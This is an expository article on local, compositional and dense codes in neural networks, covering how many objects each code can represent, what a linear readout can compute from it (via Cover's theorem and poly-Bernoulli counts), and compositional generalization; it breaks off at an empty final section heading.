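# Local, compositional and dense codes in neural networks: what each can represent and what it costs

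## What kinds of code can a neural network use?

A neural network is a collection of simple elements, called *units*, that send signals to one another over connections of varying strength. In a brain the units are neurons, and in an artificial network they are numbers that a computer calculates layer by layer. At any moment each unit has some level of activity, and the list of those levels across a group of units is an *activation pattern*. A *neural code* is the rule that matches patterns to the things they represent, such as one pattern to a green square and another to a red circle.

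Researchers have argued over such codes for more than fifty years, first in neuroscience and psychology and more recently in machine learning. The simplest code gives each thing its own unit. The alternatives represent each thing as a pattern over several units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. The choice of code affects how many things a network can tell apart and how much processing later layers must do.

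An *object* is a whole item, such as a green square, and a *feature* is a property that several objects can share, such as green. A *linear readout* is a later unit that fires when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, where x₁ to xₙ are the activities it reads, w₁ to wₙ are their weights and θ is a threshold. This is about the simplest computation the next layer can do, so we count information in a code as easy to access if a linear readout can extract it.

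### Sixteen coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised a small example that introduces the subject clearly. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) retells it in an informal note on interpretability, the attempt to work out what trained networks compute internally. A network has to represent coloured shapes, one at a time, with units that are either on (1) or off (0). If the colours are red, green, blue and black, and the shapes are circle, square, triangle and cross, there are 16 possible objects.

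A *local code* uses 16 units, one for each object. If the red objects come first, then the green ones and so on, the green square is sixth, so its pattern has a 1 in sixth place and 0s everywhere else.

A *compositional code* needs only eight units, four for the colours and four for the shapes. The green square switches on the green unit and the square unit. The green circle switches on the green unit and the circle unit, so the two patterns overlap exactly where the objects are alike.

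Four units are enough for a *dense code*, because four on-off units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Each object gets its own pattern, regardless of its colour or shape. The green square might get 1011 and the green circle 0100, which have no active unit in common even though both objects are green.

Thorpe's remaining code is a mixture, in which pairs of units stand for a colour or a shape. In Olah's labelling, units A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. One way to complete the scheme uses six units. A, B and C encode the colour, with green as 110, red as 101, blue as 011 and black as 000. D, E and F encode the shape in the same way. Unit A is on for both green and red, so its activity alone doesn't determine the colour. A readout can still detect green by computing A + B − C and firing when the result exceeds 1.

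| Code | Thorpe's name | Units | Pattern for "green square" | Average share of units active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | local | 16 | 0000 0100 0000 0000 | 1/16 |
| Compositional | semi-local | 8 | 0100 0100 | 1/4 |
| Mixed | semi-distributed | 6 | 110 110 | 1/2 |
| Dense | high-distributed | 4 | 1011 | 1/2 |

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives a way to understand every code here that has fewer than 16 units. Each unit stands for a set of objects, and the network identifies an object as the intersection of these sets. The green unit stands for the four green objects and the square unit for the four squares, and only the green square belongs to both sets. In the dense code, each unit stands for a set of eight objects with no common name. Hinton and colleagues advise giving a unit to a set only when membership in it helps predict membership in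 other sets. A unit for green things is useful if green things tend to share another property, such as being unripe. Membership in an arbitrary set of eight coloured shapes predicts no such further property.

### What counts as local

Hinton and colleagues call a representation local when it uses one computing element for each entity, and distributed when each entity is a pattern over many elements and each element helps to represent many entities. The eight-unit code fits both definitions equally well, depending on what we count as an entity. It is local if the entities are colours and shapes, since green, for example, has its own unit. It is distributed if the entities are coloured shapes, because the green square needs two units, each of which also helps to represent three other objects.

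Whether a representation is localist or distributed depends on what it is described relative to. For example, the interactive activation model of reading, a psychological model from 1981, has a layer of letter units beneath a layer of word units. In 2010 Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, pointed out that the letter layer is localist relative to letters but distributed relative to words. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto compare calling a representation distributed to calling an object "moving", which also needs a reference point.

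Much of the older debate went on without that addition. In 1972, Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* set out five "dogmas" for the study of perception. One holds that sensory systems are organized to represent the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. That number can be more than one, but readers came to link the paper with the "grandmother cell", a neuron reserved for one familiar person. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues argued for distributed codes, mainly on grounds of efficiency. They also limited their claim, since different brain regions would still handle different kinds of thing, with distributed patterns inside each region. They called this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

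Thorpe (1995) called a code local if one can tell what a unit's activity means without knowing what the other units are doing, and distributed if one can't. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, quotes this definition and makes stand-alone meaning the only test. By that test the eight-unit code is fully localist, and so is any neuron in visual cortex that responds to edges at one angle. Roy concludes that localist representation is widespread in the brain. That is unsurprising given the definition, and it is little evidence of whether whole objects have their own units, which is what most of his opponents were disputing.

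The psychologist Mike Page gave the fullest defence of local codes. *Connectionist modelling in psychology: a localist manifesto* (Page, 2000) defines a model as localist if it contains localist representations, even if it also contains distributed ones. The definition applies to a type of entity chosen by the theorist, such as words or faces. A model is localist for that type if every familiar example has at least one unit that responds maximally to it, and the maximal response signals that specific example. *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems* (Page, 2017) restates this definition. Several units may represent the same example, and a unit may respond more weakly to similar things. For instance, a unit for one's great-aunt may respond somewhat to one's grandmother.

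Page wanted a definition sharp enough to leave no room for "semi-distributed" codes, which rules out two of Thorpe's four labels. Under this definition, the 16-unit code for the coloured shapes is localist for objects. The eight-unit code is localist for colours but not for objects, because its green unit responds just as strongly to a green circle as to a green square, and no other unit picks out the green square either.

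In *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, Spratling and Johnson (2004) doubted that the distinction marks two kinds of code, and they questioned both of the properties people usually use to draw it.

What a single unit responds to doesn't determine whether a code is local or distributed. In ASCII, the binary code that computers use for text, each bit is on for many characters, which makes it a standard example of a distributed code. But a grandmother cell, in a local code, would also be on for many inputs, because there are many different views of grandmother. Whether the unit's preferred input has a meaningful label can't be the test either, since inventing a word for that input would then turn a distributed code into a local one.

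The other property is how many units are active. Spratling and Johnson imagine a network with one unit per letter, so that one unit responds to one letter and two respond when two letters are shown. If the number of active units determines the type of code, adding the second letter switches the network from a local code to a distributed one, though the network itself hasn't changed. They propose using "local" and "distributed" only for how a network represents a particular stimulus. *Local versus distributed* (2005), a later commentary on Page's manifesto, calls the pair "a poor taxonomy" in its subtitle.

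These objections hold against calling a network simply local or distributed, but they are much weaker once we specify which entities we mean. The letter network is local for letters and distributed for pairs of letters, whatever is on the screen. Even with the entities specified, "distributed" can describe very different codes, such as the eight-unit and four-unit codes for objects.

### What "distributed" can mean

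Olah deals with this by splitting the word. He finds two substantial ideas in it, plus a trivial one.

*Composition* means that an object's pattern is put together from the patterns of its features. The eight-unit code is distributed in this sense.

*Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions to store them in. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, describes activity geometrically. A group of n units defines a space with one axis per unit, and an activation pattern is a point in that space. A feature can be any direction in the space, not just an axis. But only n directions can all be at right angles to one another. Any further feature overlaps with existing ones, so reading it also picks up some of the others, an error called *interference*. The dense code is the extreme case of superposition, with 16 things stored in a four-dimensional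 space.

The trivial sense is *rotation*. Suppose two units that can take any value carry two features, green and square, each either present (1) or absent (0). One unit's activity is 0.71 × green + 0.71 × square, and the other's is 0.71 × green − 0.71 × square. A green square gives (1.41, 0) and a green circle gives (0.71, 0.71). Both units respond to both features, so an experimenter who records one unit at a time finds no unit that represents a single feature. But a readout with a weight of 0.71 on each unit recovers green exactly, without interference from square, because the two feature directions are still at right angles. Olah sets this case aside because the geometry hasn't changed and because it can't occur with on-off units. Rotation still matters much more than "trivial" suggests to anyone who studies networks unit by unit.

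Once rotation is set aside, Thorpe's four codes no longer form a single line from local to distributed. In Olah's account they differ in two separate respects, composition and superposition. The local code has neither, the compositional code has only composition, the dense code has only superposition, and the mixed code has some of each. People understandably put the codes on one line because, from the local code to the dense one, the number of units falls while the share of active units rises or stays the same. Neuroscientists often describe codes by that share. Rolls (2017), for instance, calls a binary code most distributed when half the neurons are active for any one stimulus, and sparse when only a small proportion are. But a single line hides the fact that the local and dense codes both store whole objects, with no separate place for green or square.

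Composition and superposition compete for the same activity patterns, so more of one tends to mean less of the other. With m on-off units there are 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in every possible combination, the code needs 2ⁿ patterns to keep the combinations apart, so n can't exceed m. If the stored items never occur together, each needs only one pattern and the units can hold 2ᵐ items, though recovering them takes a non-linear step. The threshold in a linear readout is enough to pick out any single item (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ > 2 holds only for the pattern 1011), but there are many sets of several items that it can't pick out. Olah thinks this competition makes it misleading to credit "distributed representations" with both generalising to new cases and holding more features than there are units, because the first benefit comes from composition and the second from superposition.

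On the coloured shapes, a code can use every available pattern and still be compositional. Suppose two units encode colour (red 00, green 01, blue 10, black 11) and two encode shape in the same way. These four units carry eight features and use all 16 patterns, and every object's pattern is still its colour's pattern followed by its shape's pattern. Olah's claim that maximal superposition is only possible without composition is therefore a little too strong here. The scheme works because an object has exactly one colour and one shape. As Olah explains in discussing "limited composition", when many combinations never occur, the patterns reserved for them can be used for something else. The eight-unit code uses only 16 of its 2⁸ = 256 patterns, and the mixed code saves two units by leaving fewer patterns unused. This saving causes a problem if the network ever has to represent two colours at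 once. In the mixed code, green with red and green with blue both switch on A, B and C.

The number of units alone isn't enough to tell what kind of code a network has. The term "dense" is best kept for codes that assign patterns without regard to features.

Plaut and McClelland had already suggested replacing the single line with two dimensions, but theirs were sparsity, the fraction of units that an entity activates, and perplexity, which measures how unrelated the things that activate a unit are. Perplexity is high for a unit in the dense code and low for the green unit. It describes single units, while superposition describes how feature directions lie relative to one another. In the rotated code, for example, each unit responds to two unrelated features, but there is no superposition. A researcher can estimate perplexity from recordings of a few neurons, but would need to know what the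 features are to establish superposition. Olah presents his distinction as an informal note, doesn't claim to have been first, and supports it with constructed examples, so it classifies codes but doesn't show which ones networks use.

### Expressivity and efficiency

We need two measures to compare codes. One is *expressivity*, or what a code makes possible, which has two parts: how many objects the code can hold, and which functions of those objects a linear readout can compute. A code can do well on one part and badly on the other. The dense code holds all 16 objects, but for most ways of assigning patterns to objects, no linear readout can pick out all the green ones. In the local code, a linear readout can pick out any set of objects, such as all the red ones, by putting a positive weight on each of their units. Olah warns that it would be odd to say the local code contains a feature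 "red" just because a readout can compute it.

*Efficiency* depends on how many units, how much activity and how many training examples the code needs. For the first two, Hinton and colleagues use a standard formula from information theory. A unit that is on a fraction p of the time conveys −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. If all 16 objects are equally common, a unit conveys about 0.34 bits in the local code, 0.81 in the compositional code and a full bit in the dense code. Identifying one object among 16 takes four bits, so the dense code has no spare capacity. Spare capacity is useful when signals are unreliable, because flipping a single unit can turn one object's pattern into another's in the dense code but not in the local code. Barlow and Gardner-Medwin (2000), in *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting*, argue that a distributed code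 is more versatile than a local one but needs more neurons to detect a feature as efficiently when the data are noisy.

The codes also differ in how many training examples a readout needs, which a count of units doesn't measure. Suppose a readout has to learn to fire for green objects. In the eight-unit code, a single connection from the green unit can be enough, and every green object in training helps strengthen it. In the 16-unit code, the readout has to learn a separate connection for each of the four green objects, so training on green squares doesn't help it respond to green circles.

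## What can a later layer read from each code?

### How many objects fit

With n on-off units, a local code can represent n objects and a dense code can represent 2ⁿ. If each object has F attributes (such as colour, shape and size) and each attribute takes one of V values, a compositional code needs F × V units and can represent V^F objects.

The coloured shapes, with F = 2 and V = 4, are too few to show how much the codes differ in the number of units they need. Ten attributes with ten values each give 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, objects. A local code then needs 10 billion units, a compositional code 100 and a dense code 34, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion and 2³⁴ about 17.2 billion. Nearly all of the reduction comes from no longer giving each object its own unit. The dense code needs about a third as many units as the compositional code, however many ten-valued attributes there are, because each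 attribute takes ten units in the compositional code and about 3.3 (log₂ 10) in the dense code.

A compositional code can achieve most of that last saving. Four on-off units have 16 patterns, enough to represent ten values, so ten groups of four can represent the ten attributes separately. This takes 40 units, only six more than the dense minimum.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to current networks that turn an image into a vector. It describes the compositional case as one where n × k factors account for nᵏ images, and adds that linear readability alone doesn't guarantee this. In the local code, for example, a readout can pick out any colour or shape, but the pattern for a green square isn't the sum of a "green" pattern and a "square" pattern.

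### A selection that no weights can make

In an example from Olah, a unit in the next layer has to fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. White replaces red here as one of the four colours used so far. In the local code, picking out these objects is as easy as picking out any other set.

In the compositional code there is no black-circle unit. The readout has a weight b for black, w for white, c for circle and t for triangle, and a threshold θ. It has to satisfy four conditions:

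- accept black circles: b + c > θ
- accept white triangles: w + t > θ
- reject black triangles: b + t ≤ θ
- reject white circles: w + c ≤ θ

Adding the two acceptance conditions gives b + w + c + t > 2θ, and adding the two rejection conditions gives b + w + c + t ≤ 2θ. No weights, positive or negative, and no threshold can satisfy both. The accepted pair of objects contains the same four features as the rejected pair, so the weighted sums for each pair add up to the same total.

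Adding one *conjunctive unit*, a unit that responds to a combination of features, removes the obstacle. This unit can detect black circles by adding the black and circle units and firing only if the sum exceeds 1.5. The readout then needs a weight of 2 on this unit, 1 on white, 1 on triangle and 0 on everything else, with a threshold of 1.5. Black circles and white triangles score 2, white circles and black triangles score 1, and the other 12 objects score at most 1.

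### Counting what one readout can compute

We can measure how common such failures are by counting the sortings each code allows, where a *sorting* assigns yes or no to each of the 16 objects. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sortings, and a unit in the next layer might have to compute any of them, such as the answers to "is it green?" or "is it either blue or a cross?". The local code allows all 65,536, because each object has its own weight.

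For the compositional code, the answers can be arranged in a table with a row for each of the four colours and a column for each of the four shapes. If green has a larger weight than blue, then every shape that gets a yes with blue also gets a yes with green. The rows are therefore nested, meaning that for any two colours, one has all the yeses of the other and possibly more. Two rows fail to be nested only when each has a yes where the other has a no, as with the black circles and white triangles. Every sorting that the compositional code rules out contains this pattern for some two colours and two shapes.

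*Acyclic orientations and poly-Bernoulli numbers* (Cameron, Glass and Schumacher, 2014) counts the ways to put directions on the links of a network without creating a loop, and shows that this is equivalent to counting nested tables, the tables of 0s and 1s with no such two-by-two pattern. The same argument applies directly to the readout. A green square gets a yes when green's weight exceeds the square's hurdle, which is θ minus the square's weight. The answers therefore depend only on the order of eight numbers, the four colour weights and the four shapes' hurdles. Swapping two colours that are next to each other in this order changes no answer, so only the way the order divides into alternating runs of colours and hurdles matters.

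To count the runs, Cameron and colleagues add a dummy item of each kind, which fixes what comes first and last. The colours and their dummy make five items, and S(5, k) is the number of ways to split five items into k groups. The hurdles and their dummy split in the same number of ways. With the dummies' groups fixed at the ends, each kind has (k − 1)! possible orders of its groups. The total is the sum of ((k − 1)!)² × S(5, k)² for k from 1 to 5:

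1 + 225 + 2,500 + 3,600 + 576 = 6,902

This is one of the *poly-Bernoulli numbers*. A single readout of the compositional code can compute about 10.5% of all sortings, and the share falls quickly as the table grows. By the same formula, a readout can compute 329,462 of the roughly 33.6 million sortings for five colours and five shapes, or about 1%. For seven of each, the share is about four in a million.

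The dense code uses every pattern of its four units, so a sorting of the objects is a yes-or-no function of four binary variables. A linear readout can compute only some of these functions, known as *threshold functions*. The entry *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists 1,882 of them for four variables, or 2.9% of all yes-or-no functions of four binary variables.

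These shares make the compositional code look worse than it is, because they count every sorting equally. Most of the 65,536 are arbitrary lists of objects that no task would need. The 6,902 include those that pick out any single object, any set of colours or any set of shapes, as well as rules such as "green and square" or "green or square".

The dense code's 1,882 linearly readable sets are much less useful. Only 88 of the 1,820 possible sets of four patterns are among them. In 24 of these, the four patterns agree on two units and run through all combinations of the other two. The other 64 each consist of one pattern and three of the four patterns that differ from it in a single unit. If objects get their patterns at random, the chance that a readout can pick out the green ones is therefore below 5%, and on average fewer than one of the eight colours and shapes is readable.

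Changing which object gets which pattern leaves the number of readable sortings at 1,882 but changes which sortings are readable. In the four-unit scheme with two units for colour and two for shape, each colour's four patterns agree on two units, so all eight features are readable. The count therefore measures how flexible a set of patterns is, but not whether the patterns are assigned to objects in a useful way.

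### Dimension and Cover's theorem

The counts depend heavily on how many dimensions the patterns span, which is the largest number of patterns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The local code's patterns span 16 dimensions. The compositional code has eight units, but its patterns span only seven dimensions. The activities of its four colour units always add up to 1, and so do those of its four shape units, so any unit's activity can be calculated from the other seven. The dense code's patterns span four dimensions.

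A threshold works like a weight on an extra unit that is always on, so it gives the dense code a fifth dimension. It adds no dimension to the local or compositional code, because a sum of units in each is already constant.

A theorem usually credited to the information theorist Thomas Cover and dated to 1965 connects dimension to the number of sortings. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Let C(p, d) be the number of ways in which a linear readout can sort p points in d dimensions, counting the threshold as one of the dimensions. Now add a point. Every old sorting extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if the boundary between yes and no can pass exactly through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so this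 happens for C(p, d − 1) of the old sortings. Hence

C(p + 1, d) = C(p, d) + C(p, d − 1)

A single point can be sorted in two ways, so C(p, d) is twice the sum of (p − 1 choose i) for i from 0 to d − 1, where (n choose i) is the number of ways to pick i things out of n.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force, notes that many others had already proved this result, using variants of an argument by the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. Cover's contribution in the report was to extend the result to curved boundaries and to random patterns.

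The theorem assumes that the points are in *general position*, meaning that every set of d or fewer points is linearly independent. Points that are not in general position allow fewer sortings, so for them the formula is an upper bound. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) states this bound for any set of points.

| Code | Units | Dimensions, with threshold | Cover's formula for 16 points | Sortings one readout can compute |
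|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 16 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Compositional | 8 | 7 | 19,898 | 6,902 |
| Mixed | 6 | 7 | 19,898 | 6,902 |
| Dense | 4 | 5 | 3,882 | 1,882 |

When objects come one at a time, a linear readout can compute the same things from the mixed code as from the compositional code, even though the mixed code has two fewer units. Its four colour patterns (110, 101, 011 and 000) are linearly independent if the threshold is counted as an extra unit that is always on. A readout can therefore give each colour any score, just as it can with four separate colour units.

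The compositional code falls well short of its ceiling because some sets of just four patterns are linearly dependent. Added unit by unit, the patterns for black circle and white triangle give the same total as those for black triangle and white circle, which is the same equality that produced the contradiction. The dense code has dependences of this kind too. For example, 0000 and 0011 add up to the same total as 0001 and 0010.

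Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) prove bounds for such cases in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*. The number of sortings lies below Cover's formula for r dimensions, where r is the dimension the points span, and above the formula for s dimensions, where s is the largest number such that any s of the points are independent. In the compositional code, any three patterns are independent but some sets of four aren't, so s is 3 and the bounds are 242 and 19,898. These bounds are far apart, so dimension alone doesn't narrow the count much when the patterns have this much structure.

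Dimension is a more reliable guide to what an extra unit contributes. A unit that sums green and square, with activity 0, 1 or 2, adds no new dimension, because a readout could compute that sum itself. A conjunctive unit adds a dimension because it applies a threshold to the sum. The review *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* draws the same contrast between neurons that mix colour and form linearly and those that mix them nonlinearly.

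Adding one conjunctive unit for black circles gives the compositional code eight dimensions. A later layer can then put black circles in either group without changing how it sorts the other 15 objects, so the number of sortings is twice the number available for those 15. Cameron and colleagues' table for a network with one link missing gives 5,000 for the 15 objects, which raises the total from 6,902 to 10,000. Nine conjunctive units, one for each combination of three of the colours with three of the shapes, raise the dimension to 16 and make every sorting available. The code then has 17 units, one more than the local code.

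The review also describes the number of possible classifications as growing exponentially with dimension, but this holds only while the dimension is small compared with the number of objects. For 16 objects, Cover's formula gives 3,882 classifications at five dimensions, 32,768 at eight, and all 65,536 at sixteen. Half the classifications are possible at eight dimensions because, as Cover's report shows, a linear threshold unit can handle about two random patterns per adjustable weight. Most classifications are possible below that number of patterns and most are impossible above it, with a sharper transition as the dimension grows.

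A task can also limit the dimensions a readout can use. Often the readout has to give the same answer for every view of an object, wherever it appears in an image. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) proves that the dimension in Cover's formula is then the number of dimensions left after averaging each pattern over all its views, which can be much smaller than the number of units.

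### What another layer changes

All of these counts are for a single linear readout, and the choice of readout makes a great difference here. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends that comparisons between codes specify the permitted readout, the statistics of the features and the computation required.

With one layer of threshold units between the code and the readout, the dense code allows all 65,536 sortings instead of 1,882. Each unit can detect one pattern of the dense code, so 16 units turn it into a local code, but eight are enough for any particular sorting. If eight or fewer objects should get a yes, the layer detects those. If more than eight should, it detects the rest, and the readout gives them negative weights. The compositional code reaches the same total in the same way, so its lead of 6,902 to 1,882 disappears. The dense code already contained the information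 needed for every sorting, and its count was low only because a weighted sum can compute so few of them from it.

Cover's report describes a less drastic version of the same step, in which the readout receives products of the original measurements as extra inputs. For on-off units, each product acts as a conjunctive unit because it equals 1 only when all the units in it are on. Adding the six products of pairs takes the dense code from five dimensions to 11 and raises the upper limit on the number of linearly separable sortings from 3,882 to 61,654. Also adding the four products of three units and the product of all four brings the code to 16 dimensions and makes every sorting linearly separable. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) generalizes this into a measure that compares the number of sortings that are linearly separable after a nonlinear transformation with the maximum,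 which is 2 to the power of the number of points.

A single neuron in a brain may not need the extra layer, because its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, can combine inputs nonlinearly before the cell body adds them up. *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* examines this as a way for one neuron to become selective for a combination of three or four inputs. If neurons commonly do this, the linear counts underestimate what the next neuron can read.

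Some functions can be harder to read than others even when all are linearly readable after a nonlinear layer, and a count of separable functions misses this difference. For example, choosing black circles and white triangles requires *exclusive or* (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, here "black" and "triangle". According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that linear readouts for the XOR of two input features are common in trained models. In the toy network that *Compressed Computation* analyses, a readout for XOR needs a weight as large as 13.3, while a readout for one of the features alone needs no weight above 4. Training methods usually penalize large weights, so they favour reading the single feature.

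Extra layers also stop being a practical remedy when there are many objects. Suppose the 10 billion objects defined by ten attributes with ten values each are assigned random patterns over 34 units, and one billion of them are green. Nothing about the patterns distinguishes the green objects from the rest, so a later network has to store which ones they are. Specifying an arbitrary one billion items out of 10 billion takes about 4.7 billion bits, however many layers the network has, and learning the list also requires training examples. Identifying green objects takes one connection in the 100-unit compositional code and four in the 40-unit code, one for each unit that encodes the colour. For large numbers of objects, then, most of the storage is needed because patterns are assigned arbitrarily, and using few units adds little to it.

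## Which codes extend to objects never seen before?

Suppose a network's training includes every colour and every shape but never a green square. The local code reserves its sixth unit for that object, but no training example has activated it. Training has therefore had no examples from which to set the connections into the unit, and a readout's connection from it still has its starting weight. If that weight is zero, the readout responds the same way to a green square as to an empty screen.

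In the dense code, the other 15 objects take up 15 of the 16 patterns, so only 1011 remains for the green square. If training also leaves out the red triangle, though, two patterns remain, and the other 14 assignments don't determine which object gets which. Even with only the green square missing, its pattern need not resemble those of the other green objects, so a readout that has learned to fire for them may not fire for it.

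In the compositional code, green circles have already trained the connections of the green unit, and red squares have trained those of the square unit. A new green square switches on both units, giving 0100 0100, and a readout that detects green in other objects also detects it here. The mixed code handles the green square the same way, with the pattern 110 110. Researchers call this *compositional generalization*, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar features. It doesn't extend to new features such as purple, which has no unit in the compositional code.

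### Seven objects or sixteen

The advantage is easiest to measure when a later layer has to learn a number for each object. Let that number be a colour value plus a shape value, with red 1, green 3, blue 4 and black 6, and circle 2, square 6, triangle 5 and cross 8. The network never receives these values, only the totals for the objects in its training set. The readout here gives its weighted sum directly, without a threshold. Suppose training covers the four red objects and the other three circles:

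| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Green | 5 | ? | ? | ? |
| Blue | 6 | ? | ? | ? |
| Black | 8 | ? | ? | ? |

In the compositional code, the green square's pattern equals the green circle's plus the red square's minus the red circle's, unit by unit. Any weighted sum that gives the right totals for those three objects must therefore give 5 + 7 − 3 = 9 for the green square, which is correct. The same reasoning applies to the other eight unseen objects, whatever method trained the readout.

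At least seven objects are needed to determine all the answers, because the code's patterns span seven dimensions. Not every set of seven is enough. If a set includes red circle, red square, green circle and green square, one of the four adds no information, because its total follows from the other three. Of the 11,440 possible sets of seven objects, 4,096 determine all the answers.

The local code needs all 16 objects, because each has a weight of its own that no other object affects.

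The dense code produces predictions for unseen objects, but it bases them on similarities between patterns, which need not match similarities between the objects. Its pattern for the green square, 1011, equals 1010 + 0011 − 0010. If those three patterns happen to belong to the black cross, the red triangle and the blue circle, a linear readout that fits their totals will predict a total of 14 + 6 − 6 = 14 for the green square instead of 9.

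The compositional code can give wrong outputs for new objects when the target depends on the combination of color and shape. Suppose the right output is 1 for red circles and green squares, and 0 for green circles and red squares. After training on everything except green squares, the readout gives them the output for green circles plus the output for red squares minus the output for red circles, which is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The right answer is 1. The local code's untrained readout would have given 0, which is also wrong but closer. A conjunctive unit for green squares would let the readout fit all four objects, but its weight can only be learned from green squares.

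### Why the shortest code can leave no room

The shortest code for the objects in training can be useless for new ones. Suppose a network sees eight of the 16 combinations of four colours and four shapes. Three on-off units can give each of the eight its own pattern, because 2³ = 8, while coding colour and shape separately takes four units, two for each. Pressure to use few units therefore favours the three-unit code, but the eight training objects use all of its patterns. Each unseen object must share a pattern with a familiar one, and no later layer can distinguish the two.

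Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, prove a general version of this. In their set-up, one network describes an image in a message made of discrete symbols, and a second network reconstructs the image from the message. Each position in the message acts like a unit, except that it can hold any of V symbols instead of just on or off. Training covers a fraction p of all possible objects. The shortest code that gives every training object its own message can't be compositional if at least one of these conditions holds:

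- V ≤ 1/p. Ignoring the unseen objects then saves at least one whole position.
- Rounding wastes at least one position in total. An attribute with N values needs log_V N positions, which a separate code for that attribute has to round up to a whole number.

The example of eight objects just meets the first condition, with V = 2 and 1/p = 2. With a ninth training object it would no longer meet it, because nine objects need at least four on-off units. Four units are enough for a compositional code, but such a code is no shorter than any other four-unit code, so length gives no reason to choose it. There are about 21 trillion ways to assign 16 patterns to 16 objects, and only 4! × 4! = 576 use the first two units for colour and the last two for shape.

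The second condition can hold even if training includes every object. For example, ten attributes with ten possible values each give 10 billion objects. A code for these objects needs 34 on-off units, but coding each attribute separately takes 40.

The proposition depends on a strict definition of "compositional", under which each attribute must have its own part of the message. One could number the 10 billion objects systematically and write each number in 34 binary digits. Elberg and colleagues would class this code as holistic, even though a simple rule generates it and it covers every unseen object. Their result therefore shows only that the shortest code lacks a separate part for each attribute, not that its patterns are arbitrary.

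Elberg and colleagues also compare how many bits it takes to specify each kind of code. If training covers 1% of the 10 billion objects, an arbitrary assignment is a list of 100 million patterns of about 27 bits each, or 2.7 billion bits. The compositional code needs only a table of 100 attribute values with four bits each, or 400 bits. They count one entry per attribute instead of one per value, which makes the compositional code's total even smaller, but the gap grows without limit on either count. Short messages and a short rule for producing them are thus different goals, and training a network only for short messages doesn't push it toward the short rule.

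### What a guarantee would require

The worry that networks might generalize only by luck predates these results. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system that builds thoughts from reusable symbols is automatically systematic. A network with an arbitrary pattern for each thought could represent one of these thoughts without being able to represent the other, and a network that did combine reusable parts would, in their view, just implement a symbol system. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, replied that a pattern can have parts without being a string of symbols. Paul Smolensky, for instance, proposed adding up vectors that each combine a word with its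 role in the sentence. The eight-unit code meets the easier half of the challenge, since a network that can represent green circles and red squares can also represent green squares. But the code has no way to mark who loves whom, and a similar difficulty arises when it must represent several objects at once.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a guarantee, and the fact that a network can have a compositional code doesn't provide one. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, by Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh, starts from the guarantee and works back to the code. An encoder, whose own training is finished, turns each image into a vector. For each attribute, a linear readout then gives every value a score and picks the highest. The paper sets three requirements:

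- *Divisibility*: for every combination of values, there is some vector that the readouts classify as that combination.
- *Transferability*: readouts trained on any permitted set of objects classify all combinations correctly.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, so the proof needs only transferability and stability. It covers attributes with two values and can be illustrated with two colours and two shapes, which combine into four objects. Any three of these objects form a permitted training set. The readouts learn by gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard penalty for classification errors. This method tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side.

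Suppose the training set is red circle, green circle and red square. The green circle is the only green example, so it must lie on the edge of the margin. We can scale the colour scores so that this edge is at +1 for green and −1 for red. Each of the four objects is the only example of its colour in some permitted training set, and stability makes the boundary the same for all of them. Every green object therefore scores exactly +1 and every red object exactly −1, whatever its shape. By the same argument, every circle has a shape score of +1 and every square −1.

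The widest-margin boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. For this training set, that line runs from some point P, between the red circle and the red square, to the green circle. If the training set is instead green circle, green square and red circle, the line runs from the red circle to some point Q, between the green circle and the green square. Because of stability, both lines have the same length and direction, so the shape score changes by the same amount along each. Both circles have the highest shape score, so going from P to the green circle can't lower the score, and going from the red circle to Q can't raise it. The change must therefore be zero, which means P and Q also have the highest score, so P is the red circle and Q is the green circle.

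The step from red to green is therefore the same for circles and squares, and each object's vector is a starting point plus a colour step and a shape step. The colour step leaves the shape score unchanged, so it is at right angles to the shape step, and the four objects' vectors form a rectangle. The same reasoning works for any number of two-valued attributes. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that a code with this structure meets all three requirements under this training method.

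### How necessary is "necessary"?

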